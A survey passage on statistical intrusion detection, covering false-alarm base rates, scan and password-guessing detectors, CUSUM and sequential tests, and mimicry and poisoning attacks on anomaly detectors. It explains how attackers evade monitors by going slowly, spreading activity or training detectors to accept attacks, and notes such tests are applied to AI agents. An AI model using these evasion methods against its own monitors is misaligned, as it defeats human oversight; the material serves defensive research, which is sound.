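*b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of intrusions that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Because *b* is tiny, most alarms are false unless *f* is tiny too. Reducing false alarms therefore raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the last few intrusions does. If *f* falls to one in 100,000, the site gets one false alarm a day and about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the detector also misses 30% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real.

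A site could in principle investigate 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep doing so when almost all of them were false. He found no experiments on how security staff respond, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

He then compared his target of one false alarm per 100,000 events with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times as high. The best detector in a large test sponsored by the US military came close to the target. So did one that looked for unusual sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. But the military test used simulated traffic, and its detectors did much worse on attacks that were new to them.

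The target depends on assumptions that Axelsson called subjective. The most important one here is that each intrusion affects only one event. This suits a sudden break-in, but a slow attack may leave traces in hundreds of events, giving more evidence to a detector that can combine them. This raises what Axelsson called the "unit of analysis" problem, which is how much data a detector should examine before anyone can say it has missed an intrusion.

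The unit also affects how many chances the detector has to be wrong. If it judged 10,000 source addresses once a day instead of 100,000 events, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms. If two of the addresses belonged to attackers and it caught both, one alarm in six would be real, compared with one in 51 when it judged events.

Another response is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course. Waiting also gives a real intruder more time to work.

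The problem remained in 2022, when Erbacher revisited Axelsson's argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and called on researchers to analyse false alarms as thoroughly as correct ones.

### What a longer window costs

Suppose 1,000 outside machines have legitimate business with a network. Each contacts the network at random moments, four times an hour on average, and reaches a different machine each time. With Snort's threshold of five contacts in 60 seconds, together they would cause about one false alarm every two months.

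An administrator who wanted to catch slower scans might keep the threshold at five but extend the window to an hour. This would cause about 8,900 false alarms a day, because a machine that averages four contacts an hour will make five or more in 37% of hours.

Raising the threshold to 18 an hour solves that problem. The group would then cause about one false alarm every five or six months, fewer than under the original rule. The new rule would also catch a scan that sends one probe every three minutes, which is 12 times too slow for the original rule. The threshold doesn't have to rise in proportion to the window, to 300 an hour, because random ups and downs partly cancel over a longer period. The detector also makes 60 times fewer judgements. However, it needs more memory and takes 51 minutes to raise the alarm.

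But this only works because the harmless machines all behave alike. Suppose ten search-engine crawlers, programs that collect web pages, also visit the network, and each contacts 30 machines an hour at random moments. Together they would trigger the 60-second rule about 2.5 times a day and the hourly rule about 240 times a day, because each crawler makes more than 18 contacts in almost every hour. If there were also two real scans a day and the hourly rule caught both, more than 99% of its alarms would be false.

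The administrator could exempt the crawlers, but would have to add an exemption for each new one. Raising the threshold well above 30 would also stop the alerts they trigger, but the detector would then miss slower scans. A crawler and a patient attacker can contact the same number of machines in an hour, so no choice of window and threshold will separate them by count alone.

### Keeping the most unusual packets

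A crawler mostly visits web servers, which receive many other visitors, while a scanner also tries addresses and ports that hardly anyone uses. *Practical Automated Detection of Stealthy Portscans* (2002), by Stuart Staniford, James Hoagland and Joseph McAlerney, describes SPICE, a scan detector designed around this difference.

SPICE first estimates the probability of each packet (a small unit of data sent over a network) from the network's past traffic. For example, it might use how often past packets went to the same combination of address and port. The packet's *anomaly score* is the negative logarithm of this probability, so rare packets score highly. With base-2 logarithms, a packet of a kind that makes up a quarter of all traffic scores 2, and a one-in-a-million packet scores about 20.

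The score then determines how long SPICE keeps the packet in memory. SPICE soon discards ordinary packets but keeps unusual ones much longer, so that they are still there when the next probe in a slow scan arrives.

This makes a long memory practical. In the earlier example, 30 days of traffic took up 415 gigabytes. If the detector kept only the most unusual packet in every 100,000, the same 30 days would take up about 4 megabytes, less than storing every packet for 60 seconds.

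Finally, SPICE links packets that resemble each other, for instance because they came from the same source or went to neighbouring addresses. It then uses simulated annealing to search for the grouping that best fits these links. This method tries many rearrangements and accepts some that make the fit worse, but fewer as the search goes on. A group of related, unusual packets is a likely scan, even if the packets arrived days apart.

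The rules in Snort and Bro keep the latest events and discard older ones, even if they are strange. SPICE instead keeps the most suspicious events, so an attacker can no longer rely on a probe being discarded after a minute or an hour. SPICE can also link probes by features other than a shared source, so in principle it can connect probes that an attacker has divided among several machines.

The method depends on the scan looking unusual. A probe of a busy web server's usual port gets a low score because it looks like any other visit, and SPICE soon discards it. A broad scan is easier to catch because it also reaches many addresses and ports that receive little traffic. Harmless packets can be rare too, for example when someone installs a new service or mistypes an address, and SPICE keeps these in memory along with the probes. The grouping step therefore has to distinguish a scan from a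 collection of unrelated oddities.

A detector can also avoid depending on scan speed by watching the machines a scan might reach. Harang and Mell (2015), in *Evasion-Resistant Network Scan Detection*, evaluated the behaviour of machines inside the network instead of looking for unusual connection patterns or traffic rates from outside sources. Their algorithm works at any scan rate and requires no advance information about the network except which machines are inside it.

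In tests on live data from a large organisation's network and on simulated scans, the algorithm wrongly flagged 0.000034% of inbound flows (series of packets between two machines), or about one in 2.9 million. At that rate, a network with 100 million inbound flows a day would get about 34 false alarms daily. By Axelsson's argument, whether this is tolerable depends on how many real scans the network receives.

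Harang and Mell also combined their algorithm with a simple rate limit and the threshold random walk, which weighs a source's successful and failed connection attempts. The combination detected 94.44% of scans. However, the false-positive rate is for the new algorithm alone, not the combination.

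## Adding up weak evidence: sequential tests since 2004

The threshold random walk, one of the methods that Harang and Mell combined, keeps a running score for each outside machine that contacts a network. Each new connection attempt moves the score up or down, no matter how long ago the previous attempt came, so the method has no time window. It is a *sequential test*, a statistical test that updates the evidence after every event and stops when there is enough to decide.

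### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald set out the theory in his 1947 book *Sequential Analysis*. His test compares two explanations of the same events. In scan detection, these are that the source is harmless and that it is a scanner. After each event, the detector divides the probability that a scanner would produce it by the probability that a harmless source would, then multiplies the result into a running product called the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 10 means that a scanner would be ten times as likely as a harmless source to produce the events so far.

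The test has two thresholds. If the ratio rises to the upper one, the detector raises an alarm. If it falls to the lower one, the detector accepts the source as harmless. In between, the detector waits for more events. The operator chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and the smallest acceptable share of attacks to detect, β, and then sets:

upper threshold = β / α

lower threshold = (1 − β) / (1 − α)

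With α at 1% and β at 99%, the upper threshold is 99 and the lower one is 1/99.

An alarm requires a ratio of at least 99, so a scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a harmless source to produce any given sequence of events that ends in one. Summed over all such sequences, the chance of an alarm is also at least 99 times as high for a scanner. A scanner's chance can't exceed 100%, so a harmless source's chance is at most 1/99, or about 1.01%.

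Wald's limit holds however many events the test takes. By contrast, a rule with a one-minute window risks a false alarm every minute a harmless source keeps visiting. But Wald's limit covers only one test of one source. A detector that starts a new test each time the last one ends risks another false alarm with each test. False alarms also add up across sources. Even a 1% chance per source would produce about 100 false alarms among 10,000 harmless sources.

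### Four failed connections

In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004), Jung, Paxson and colleagues applied Wald's test to port scans. They relied on the fact that a scanner doesn't know which machines and services exist on the network, so most of its connection attempts fail. A legitimate user usually starts from a machine's name and reaches a working server.

They assumed that a harmless source's attempts succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20%. A scanner's attempt is then four times as likely to fail (80% against 20%), so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4. Starting from 1, the ratio reaches 64 after three straight failures and 256 after four, which is past the threshold of 99. The four failures can take a second or a month, provided the detector still has the ratio stored. If some attempts succeed, the failures must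 outnumber the successes by four. Repeat attempts to reach the same machine don't count.

Because the ratio jumps from 64 to 256, the test is stricter than the operator asked for. A harmless source that fails 20% of the time has only a 0.4% chance of triggering an alarm before the detector accepts it as harmless. The jump also delays detection. A scanner that fails 80% of the time sets off the alarm after 6.6 attempts on average, whereas the approximate formula that Jung and colleagues used, which ignores the jump, gives 5.4.

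The test takes longer when the two kinds of source behave more alike. If a scanner's attempts succeeded 40% of the time instead of 20%, perhaps because the network was densely populated, the approximate formula would give 11.8 attempts.

### Results from two laboratories

Jung and colleagues tested the detector on a day's connection records from each of two research laboratories in Berkeley, California. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had about 6,000 machines, and the International Computer Science Institute had about 200. For comparison, they ran Bro with a threshold of 20 machines and Snort with its default of five machines in 60 seconds.

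| Laboratory | Detector | Scanners caught | Alarms that were real | Average machines contacted before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley | Threshold random walk | 96.0% | 96.3% | 4.1 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Bro | 15.0% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Snort | 12.6% | 61.5% | 14.1 |
| Computer Science Institute | Threshold random walk | 99.2% | 100% | 4.1 |
| Computer Science Institute | Bro | 2.9% | 100% | 36.9 |
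| Computer Science Institute | Snort | 2.9% | 100% | 6.0 |

The new detector raised 30 false alarms at the larger laboratory, 29 of which flagged web crawlers or proxies (machines that pass on other people's traffic). Crawlers follow broken links to machines that no longer exist, so a detector that counts failed connections still flags some crawlers as scanners.

The gap between the detectors is less certain than it appears in the table, because nobody knew which sources were scanners. Bro had flagged 121 sources at the larger laboratory, and Jung and colleagues added 692 suspects, mainly because most of the machines the suspects tried to reach had not responded. Their own detector measures something similar, and they conceded that the argument was "nearly circular". This labelling also explains Bro's score of 15%, which is the 121 sources it had flagged as a share of all 813. The labels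 are probably not far wrong, though, because the suspects also resembled known attackers in the number of inactive machines they tried.

The figures also leave out every source that contacted fewer than four machines, because the detector can't reach a decision about those. This excludes most of the suspects. At the larger laboratory, only 692 of the 54,921 suspects tried four or more machines that day. The other 98.7% may have included worms (programs that spread from machine to machine) that were scanning the whole internet and happened to reach the laboratory once or twice. The records covered only 24 hours, so the experiment didn't test the detector on scans that last for weeks.

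The detector was also so sensitive that it flagged more sources than the larger laboratory could block. When Jung and colleagues included worms and other known attacks, it flagged nearly 14,000 sources there in one day, but the laboratory's blocking system couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day, so someone would still have had to decide which scanners were worth blocking.

Researchers soon built on the method. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combined a sequential test with a limit on connection rates. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) applied a sequential test to the rate at which a machine contacts new destinations. Researchers have since used sequential tests on AI agents.

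### A running total that never goes below zero

Wald's test suits a question with a fixed answer, such as whether a source is a scanner. But a bank clerk may be honest for five years and then start stealing, and a sensor may work for months before someone tampers with it. A detector that has judged either one harmless and stopped testing will miss the change.

The CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps watching for a change:

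S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the excess over the baseline at step *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the detector subtracts at every step. The total, S, starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds *h*. With *k* = 1 and *h* = 20, a steady excess of 3 adds 2 to the total at each step and triggers an alarm at the eleventh step. A detector that compared each step's excess separately with a limit of 10 would never raise an alarm.

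The total can't fall below zero, so past good behaviour can't offset later harm. Without that rule, a clerk whose account ran slightly below the baseline for five years would build up a large negative total, and could then steal a great deal before the total returned to zero.

This formula also limits how much an attacker can take unnoticed. Setting negative totals to zero can only raise them, so at every step:

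S(t) ≥ S(t − 1) + x(t) − k

Adding up these inequalities over *n* steps, starting from zero, gives:

S(n) ≥ total excess − kn

If there has been no alarm, S(n) is at most *h*, and therefore:

total excess ≤ h + kn

With *k* = 1 and *h* = 20, an attacker can add at most 120 in 100 steps without triggering an alarm. A detector with a limit of 10 per step would allow almost 1,000.

The CUSUM's limit still grows with time, though. After 10,000 steps it is 10,020, because an excess of 1 or less per step never adds anything to the running total. A patient attacker can therefore still repeat a harmful step forever, but the largest such step is now 1 instead of just under 10. A lifetime cap of 120 would allow the same total after a million steps as after 100.

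The allowance exists because harmless activity fluctuates, which the calculation above leaves out. Even if the fluctuations average zero, their running total drifts further from zero over time, so a detector without the allowance would eventually raise a false alarm about almost everyone. Repeatedly subtracting *k* pulls the total back toward zero. A smaller *k* leaves less room for a slow attack, but to keep the false-alarm rate the same, the operator then has to raise *h* and wait longer for alarms.

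### Attacks on a water plant

In industrial control, x(t) is usually the size of the residual, the difference between a sensor reading and its predicted value. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) reviewed earlier work on detecting attacks from residuals and found that the vast majority of it tested each residual separately. One exception was a 2011 study of chemical process control by a team including Alvaro Cárdenas, who also worked on the 2016 paper.

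Urbina and colleagues showed the difference on a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage kept the water close to neutral by running an acid pump when the pH rose above 7.05 and stopping it when the pH fell below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the plant's filters and pipes. They wrote a simple model to predict the pH, then set up a stateless and a stateful detector, each with a false-alarm probability of 1%.

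First they fed the controller false high-pH readings so that it kept the pump running, and both detectors raised an alarm. Then they made the pump ignore commands to stop while reporting that it had stopped. Only the stateful detector caught this, because the discrepancy persisted but was too small at each step to trigger the stateless detector.

Neither attack was designed to stay hidden. The researchers pointed out that attacks that a detector can catch are very easy to create, so a high detection rate in such a test proves little. They therefore measured how much damage an undetected attacker can do for a given average time between false alarms, and the stateful tests allowed less damage. Their poster, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, plots this trade-off.

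The design of the plant's controller also affected the damage. An integral controller, which responds to the accumulated error as well as the latest one, could limit the damage an attacker did by secretly manipulating a pump or valve, because it kept correcting the error even when no detector had raised an alarm. Urbina and colleagues also found that attackers had more difficulty staying hidden when they manipulated pumps and valves than when they falsified sensor readings.

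### Why time helps the defender

Random variation hides a slow attack at first, but less and less as time passes. Suppose an account has two harmless failed logins an hour on average, at random moments, and an attacker adds one wrong guess an hour. Nobody could tell three failures in an hour from two. Over *t* hours, however, the attacker adds *t* failures, while the standard deviation of the harmless count is only √(2*t*). (This follows from the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of its average.)

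After 32 hours, the account should have had 64 harmless failures, with a standard deviation of 8. The attacker has added 32, or four standard deviations, bringing the total to 96. Harmless failures alone would reach 96 in only about one 32-hour period in 9,000. If the threshold stays at four standard deviations, the total has about an even chance of reaching it after 32 hours and about a 90% chance after 64 hours.

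An attacker can delay this by guessing more slowly. At *r* guesses an hour, the excess takes 32/*r*² hours to reach four standard deviations. Halving the rate from one guess an hour to one every two hours multiplies the time by four, from 32 hours to 128, and the attacker makes 64 guesses instead of 32. The excess still reaches four standard deviations eventually, whereas a slow enough attacker can evade a detector without memory indefinitely.

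Spreading the guesses over several accounts has the same effect. Suppose the attacker divides one guess an hour evenly among *m* accounts, each with two harmless failures an hour, and the defender watches each account separately. Detection then takes 32*m*² hours. For ten accounts, that is 3,200 hours, or more than four months, during which the attacker makes 3,200 guesses, 100 times as many as against a single account.

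If the defender adds up the failures on all ten accounts, the total is 20 harmless failures and one hostile one an hour. The excess then reaches four standard deviations after 320 hours, or about 13 days. For an attack spread across *m* accounts, adding up exactly those accounts reduces the time from 32*m*² hours to 32*m* hours.

The defender doesn't know which accounts to add up. A total across all 1,000 accounts at a site would include 2,000 harmless failures an hour, and the same attack would take 32,000 hours, or more than three and a half years, to stand out. Watching each account separately would be ten times faster. With 1,000 accounts, a site-wide total is faster only if the attacker uses at least 32 of them (the square root of 1,000, rounded up). A defender who wants to catch both narrow and widely spread attacks therefore has to count failures both per account and across the site.

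### When the baseline is wrong

All these times assume that the defender knows the harmless rate exactly and it never changes. If the account's owner buys a second phone and starts mistyping the password three times an hour instead of twice, the result looks exactly like the attack. More evidence doesn't help, because it only strengthens the case that something has changed.

Even a steady baseline has to be estimated from past records, which also contain random variation. Suppose the detector estimates the rate from 32 hours of clean history. After another 32 hours, the uncertainty in the estimate is as large as the random variation in the new count, and the attacker's 32 extra failures amount to only 2.8 standard deviations. As the detector keeps watching, the excess approaches four standard deviations but never reaches it. To detect slower attacks, a defender also needs a longer history,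 and conditions have to stay the same throughout.

Alsaleh and van Oorschot, in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that many networks have machines and services that come and go. When a service stops, its regular visitors suddenly produce failed connections. Jung and colleagues had presented their detector as needing no adjustment from one site to the next. Alsaleh (2011), in *Defenses Against Network Scanning and Other Malicious Remote Host Activity*, tested selected scan detectors on later traffic and found that there was often a crucial trade-off between catching scans and avoiding false alarms, partly because the detectors couldn't adapt to the network and partly because operators had no good rule for setting them by hand.

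The defender also needs enough memory. A CUSUM stores only one number for each account, so a million accounts need about 8 megabytes. The threshold random walk must also store which machines each source has tried, and an attacker can fill that memory by sending traffic from many false addresses. If the program makes room by deleting old records, as the 1980 prototype did after 15 days, it also deletes a slow attacker's score.

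Finally, the detector has to attribute each event to the right source. Jung and colleagues noted that several machines can share one internet address, and that one machine can have several addresses over time. If an attacker's address changes every day, the detector has to start over each day. If an attacker shares an address with a hundred honest users, either the users' successes offset the attacker's failures or the detector blocks everyone at that address.

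### Wrong passwords across a whole site

Attackers were already spreading password guesses over many addresses in the 2000s. In Haugsness (2008), *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, a reader reported 216 login attempts on one system in 32 hours, from at least 138 addresses, so most addresses could have made only one or two. (SSH, or Secure Shell, is a standard way to log in to a computer remotely.) The system never received more than 20 attempts in an hour. No single address looked suspicious, but the full list of attempts plainly did, because the different machines worked through usernames in almost perfect sequence, starting from "aaa".

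*The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013) describes a network of hijacked machines that guessed passwords this way and kept breaking into Linux computers for several years.

Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, responded by combining evidence across the whole site instead of by address. They studied login records from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory from 2005 to 2012, covering 2,243 servers and 4,364 users. They first removed the obvious attackers, those who failed at least 20 times in an hour on one server without ever succeeding. This left attacks that a simple limit per address would miss, mixed with ordinary mistakes.

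The detector counts the failures in every 100 password logins at the site. Grouping by number of logins instead of by hours avoids comparing busy periods with quiet ones, since two failures out of four logins mean much less than 25 out of 50. It also detects fast attacks sooner, because the next 100 logins arrive more quickly.

In the records that Javed and Paxson used to set the detector, an average of 7 logins in 100 failed, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If each login had failed independently with the same probability, the standard deviation would have been about 2.6. It was higher because some people make more mistakes than others, and someone who has forgotten a password tends to fail several times in a row. A detector that ignored this would flag ordinary variation as an attack. Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the probability of failure vary.

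They then applied a CUSUM with *k* = 5 and *h* = 20. If an attack adds ten failures to each group of 100 logins, the total rises by about 5 per group and passes 20 at the fifth. The site had about 500 such logins a day, so detection takes about a day.

The next table shows what the paper's model predicts for different alarm levels, converted into time at 500 logins a day.

| Alarm level *h* | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the attack |
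|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 days | 14 hours |
| 20 | 2 years | 1 day |
| 30 | 55 years | 34 hours |
| 40 | 1,450 years | 43 hours |

Raising the alarm level by ten makes false alarms about 26 times rarer but adds only ten hours to the detection delay. This is the main reason to use a CUSUM when the model of harmless behaviour is correct.

With *h* = 20, the model predicts about four false alarms in eight years, but the detector raised 12 when Javed and Paxson ran it on records from which they had removed suspected attackers. (The paper gives a prediction of two a year, or 16 in total, but that doesn't follow from its own figure of one in every 3,720 groups of 100 logins.) One possible reason for the extra alarms is that harmless failures are also linked from one group of logins to the next, for example when someone spends two days trying to remember a password.

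An attacker can still stay below the allowance. Javed and Paxson estimated that someone could make up to 45 guesses a day on average without detection. The long-run limit should be lower, because six to nine extra failures per 100 logins also build up, though more slowly. To continue indefinitely, an attacker would have to stay at about five per 100, or roughly 25 guesses a day across the entire site, however many addresses the guesses came from.

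### Finding the addresses behind an alarm

A site-wide alarm shows that something is wrong but not who is responsible. Javed and Paxson first removed the address with the most failures and checked whether the alarm remained. In about three-quarters of cases the alarm disappeared, which meant that one busy attacker had caused it. For the rest, they excluded people who had previously logged in successfully from the same address with the same username or one that differed by a single character. They then looked for addresses that had tried the same servers or usernames. They did part of this by hand, which was practical only because there were few alarms.

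The detector flagged 99 periods as attacks, but nine were false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns involving 9,306 addresses, and the longest attack lasted about a month and a half. The detector classified only 37 harmless addresses as attackers. Two campaigns broke in, and as far as the researchers could tell, the laboratory had missed one of them.

One campaign in September 2008 used 88 machines, each making about nine guesses an hour. They tried six usernames, all valid at the laboratory, and the researchers found no trace of it at the four other sites they checked. This strongly suggests that someone chose the laboratory as a target. Another campaign, in the autumn of 2009, used 1,734 machines that averaged fewer than six guesses an hour. Its timing closely matched that of attacks Hansteen had recorded on decoy servers in Norway, so it was probably part of a much wider operation.

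A detector that added up each address's activity across the whole network, instead of on one server, could have caught a large fraction of the 35 campaigns, so these results don't show that all of them required site-wide counting. Javed and Paxson point to three that such a detector would have missed. They had no independent list of attacks, so nobody knows how many their own detector missed.

Later work looked for other ways to group the addresses. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts* (2019), Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr reasoned that an attacker who uses many machines will probably run the same software on all of them, so a defender who identifies the software can link the machines. This avoids mixing the attacker's guesses with other users' failed logins, but it works only while the software is recognisable. Password guessing remains a threat, according to *Where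 The Wild Things Are*, a 2024 study by Singh, Gautam and colleagues of attacks on the research facility CloudLab.

### How attackers exploit forgetting

Every detector that keeps a running score needs a way to lower it, or all regular visitors will eventually trigger an alarm. *Distributed Evasive Scan Techniques and Countermeasures* (Kang, Caballero and Song, 2007) calls the rule for lowering scores an "amnesty policy" and shows that attackers exploit it.

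They distinguished two main policies. Some detectors discard evidence after a set time, so an attacker can escape by going slowly. Others, including the threshold random walk, lower a source's score when it behaves normally, so an attacker can offset suspicious behaviour with harmless behaviour. Jung and colleagues had already acknowledged this weakness and suggested giving less weight to successful connections that don't fit the way legitimate visitors use the network.

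Kang and colleagues found that the weakness is much worse when several sources share what they learn. Against the threshold random walk alone, a scan without sharing needs a number of source addresses proportional to the size of the network, because the detector soon blocks each one. With sharing, the number grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so scanning a network a thousand times as large takes only a few times as many addresses.

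Their first countermeasure is to run both kinds of detector at once and block a source if either raises an alarm. Going slowly doesn't help against the threshold random walk, and normal connections don't offset failures in a detector that counts only failures within a window. An attacker can combine the two methods of evasion, but in their calculations the number of addresses needed is again proportional to the size of the network. It also rises as the time available for the scan gets shorter, and that time is limited because the results of a slow scan go out of date, for example when administrators fix the weakness the attacker hoped to find.

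With the second countermeasure, the network responds to attempts to reach unused addresses and closed ports as if a working service were there, so the attacker can't tell which machines are real. Sharing results then hurts the attacker, because most of the shared results are false. In the researchers' analysis, a scan whose sources cooperate needs about twice as many addresses as one whose sources don't.

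Kang and colleagues supported these conclusions with mathematical analysis and simulations, and noted that the results depend on the detectors' settings and the share of addresses in use. Running two detectors also requires maintaining two systems or building a combined one, and it produces false alarms from both.

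## Detectors that learn normal behaviour, 1996 to 2010

Scan and password detectors count events that their designers consider suspicious, such as failed connections. In the 1990s, researchers also began to build detectors that learn what a program normally does and flag anything unfamiliar. These detectors can catch new attacks. They can also catch some attacks sliced by meaning, because they check both the steps and their order. But an attacker may be able to build the attack out of familiar steps, or slowly train the detector to accept it.

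### Short sequences of system calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. They monitored system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) and focused on programs with full administrator privileges, because these can do the most damage. Their main example was the mail program sendmail.

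They recorded the more than 1.5 million system calls that sendmail made while handling 112 test messages. For each kind of call, they listed the calls that followed it one place later, two places later and so on, up to the length of the window. With a window of six calls, the list had only about 1,500 entries, and hardly any new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. To check a new recording, the detector counted the combinations that were not on the list.

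Four kinds of successful attack produced unfamiliar combinations, at rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. Normal sendmail runs produced none, because the list was built from those same runs. Two failed attacks scored 0.4% and 1.7%. A forwarding loop, a configuration mistake in which two accounts keep sending each other the same message, scored 1.8%, which was higher than one of the successful attacks. Forrest and colleagues did not choose a threshold or test the detector on a working mail server, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

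They expected the method to miss an intruder who logged in with someone else's password, since the programs would then behave normally. The method also ignored each call's arguments, such as the name of the file to open.

The group's later detector, stide, stores every sequence of *k* consecutive calls from its training data and flags any sequence it has not stored. It measures sequences in calls instead of seconds, so an attacker gains nothing by pausing between calls.

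### A new sequence made of familiar pairs

Suppose a program makes only three kinds of call. It reads from a file (R), writes to the disk (W) or sends data over the network (S). In normal use it either copies a file, which produces R W R W, or sends messages and logs each one, which produces S W S W. With *k* = 2, stide stores four pairs: RW, WR, SW and WS.

An attacker now makes the program copy part of a file and then send it out, producing R W R W S W S. The six pairs in this record (RW, WR, RW, WS, SW and WS) are all familiar. With *k* = 3, stide would have stored RWR, WRW, SWS and WSW, and it would flag RWS, which never occurs in normal use.

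Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, call a sequence like RWS a *minimal foreign sequence*, an unfamiliar sequence whose shorter pieces are all familiar. Stide can't detect one that is longer than its window.

The paper's title refers to a puzzle about stide. In 1998, Forrest's group found that the detector needed a window of at least six calls to catch every attack in the group's data. Nobody knew why, and another group found that a window of two worked just as well on different data.

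Tan and Maxion first tested stide on artificial data, inserting minimal foreign sequences of two to nine events into streams of ordinary events. They tried every window length from 2 to 15 events. Stide caught a sequence whenever the window was at least as long, and missed it otherwise.

Tan and Maxion then examined 11 recordings of attacks on sendmail from the original data. In ten of them, the shortest unfamiliar sequence was two calls long. The remaining recording contained only one minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long. The rule that stide needs a window of six came from that one sequence. They couldn't be sure that the attack had caused it, because it might have been harmless behaviour missing from the training data.

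Stide can also count the unfamiliar sequences among the last 20. This helps separate an attack from an isolated oddity, but it doesn't help against an attack made entirely of familiar sequences.

A longer window helps catch attacks, but it can also cause more false alarms, because any sequence that contains an unfamiliar piece is itself unfamiliar, even if it is harmless. Tan and Maxion wrote that an unnecessarily long window uses more computing power but does not reduce accuracy, which is true of missed attacks but not necessarily of false alarms. Unix had about 180 system calls at the time, which allow 32,400 different pairs and about 34 trillion sequences of six, so a longer window requires more training data to cover all the harmless sequences. A defender also cannot work out the right length from normal data alone, because normal data contains no unfamiliar sequences.

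Tan and Maxion also tested a detector that estimates the probability of each event from the events just before it. It caught every inserted sequence at every window size they tried, but they had built those sequences from rare pieces, which such a detector can detect and stide can't. This detector would not have helped in the R, W and S example with a window of two, where all the pairs are common.

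### Attacks that look normal

An attacker who knows what a detector accepts can try to make the whole record of an attack look normal. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) called this a *mimicry attack*. The attack is possible if at least one sequence of actions achieves the attacker's aim and leaves a record that the detector accepts. Their program could search for such a sequence in less than a second, and a detector's designers could use the same kind of search to look for weaknesses.

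They tested pH, a detector descended from the 1996 system. pH slows a program down when its system calls look unfamiliar. The delay doubles with each unfamiliar sequence among the last 128, so ten unfamiliar sequences delay a call by 1,024 units of time. They trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server, then took an existing attack on that server and looked for a version that pH would accept.

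Wagner and Soto's first search found nothing, because the attack used three calls that could not appear in any accepted record. So the detector did restrict the attacker. But when they replaced those calls with others that did similar harm, the search found a version of the attack with no unfamiliar sequences.

This shows that the risk exists, but not how serious it is. Wagner and Soto tested one attack on one program, and they never ran the altered version, only confirmed that stide accepted its sequence of calls. They also assumed that the attacker could take over the program without leaving a trace in the record. Later tests on four Unix programs found that the break-in itself can look abnormal, especially if it takes many steps.

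Another open question was how easily an attacker could find out what counted as normal on a particular machine. Forrest and colleagues had hoped that each site's database would be different, so an attack that succeeded at one site might fail at another. Wagner and Soto argued, again without testing it, that machines with the same software and settings should have similar databases, and that an attacker could study some of them to predict the rest.

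pH's underlying weakness was that it checked the form of a program's behaviour but not its effect. It recorded that the program had tried to open a file, but not which file or whether the attempt had succeeded, so it could not distinguish opening the password file from opening a harmless one.

Wagner and Soto therefore recommended also recording each call's arguments and any error it returns. Some later detectors learned which arguments were normal. Others monitored control flow, the path a program takes through its own code, by checking where in the program each call came from. Researchers soon demonstrated mimicry attacks on one of these detectors too. Mimicry has since worked against detectors that use provenance graphs, which record how programs and files affect one another.

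Richer records reduce the overlap between normal and harmful behaviour, but can't always remove it. For example, a mail program can behave normally while sending a confidential file to the wrong person. A stricter definition of normal also causes more false alarms, as Forrest and colleagues pointed out in 1996.

### Teaching a detector to accept an attack

Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that they had not allowed for changes in normal behaviour. To keep up with such changes, many detectors retrain regularly on recent data. This lets an attacker influence what they learn, an attack called *poisoning*.

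Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a detector that looks for unusual amounts of traffic on an internet backbone, the network of high-capacity links between cities. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a set of data. Suppose two links get busy at the same times, and the first always carries twice as much traffic as the second. Readings of 200 and 100 fit this pattern, but 200 and 160 don't. The detector measures how far the readings are from the nearest point that fits, and raises an alarm if the square of this distance passes a threshold. On the network they studied, four patterns accounted for most of the variation across all the links.

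The attacker in the study wants to overwhelm a victim with a flood of traffic without setting off the detector. For some time beforehand, the attacker adds varying amounts of useless traffic, or *chaff*, to the route the flood will take across the network. PCA picks out whatever varies most, so with enough chaff the detector learns that large swings on this route are normal.

The detector retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it flagged. This precaution doesn't stop a slow version of the attack, which Rubinstein and colleagues called Boiling Frog. The attacker adds a little chaff in the first week and more each week after that. Each increase is small compared with the traffic the detector has just learned to accept.

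In early experiments, the team found that chaff from a single compromised site could make a flood six times as likely to escape detection, so the unpoisoned detector must have missed at most one flood in six. In the 2009 study, moderate amounts of chaff made the detector perform almost as badly as random guessing. Boiling Frog took longer than poisoning within a single week, but it could raise the share of missed attacks just as high with far less chaff.

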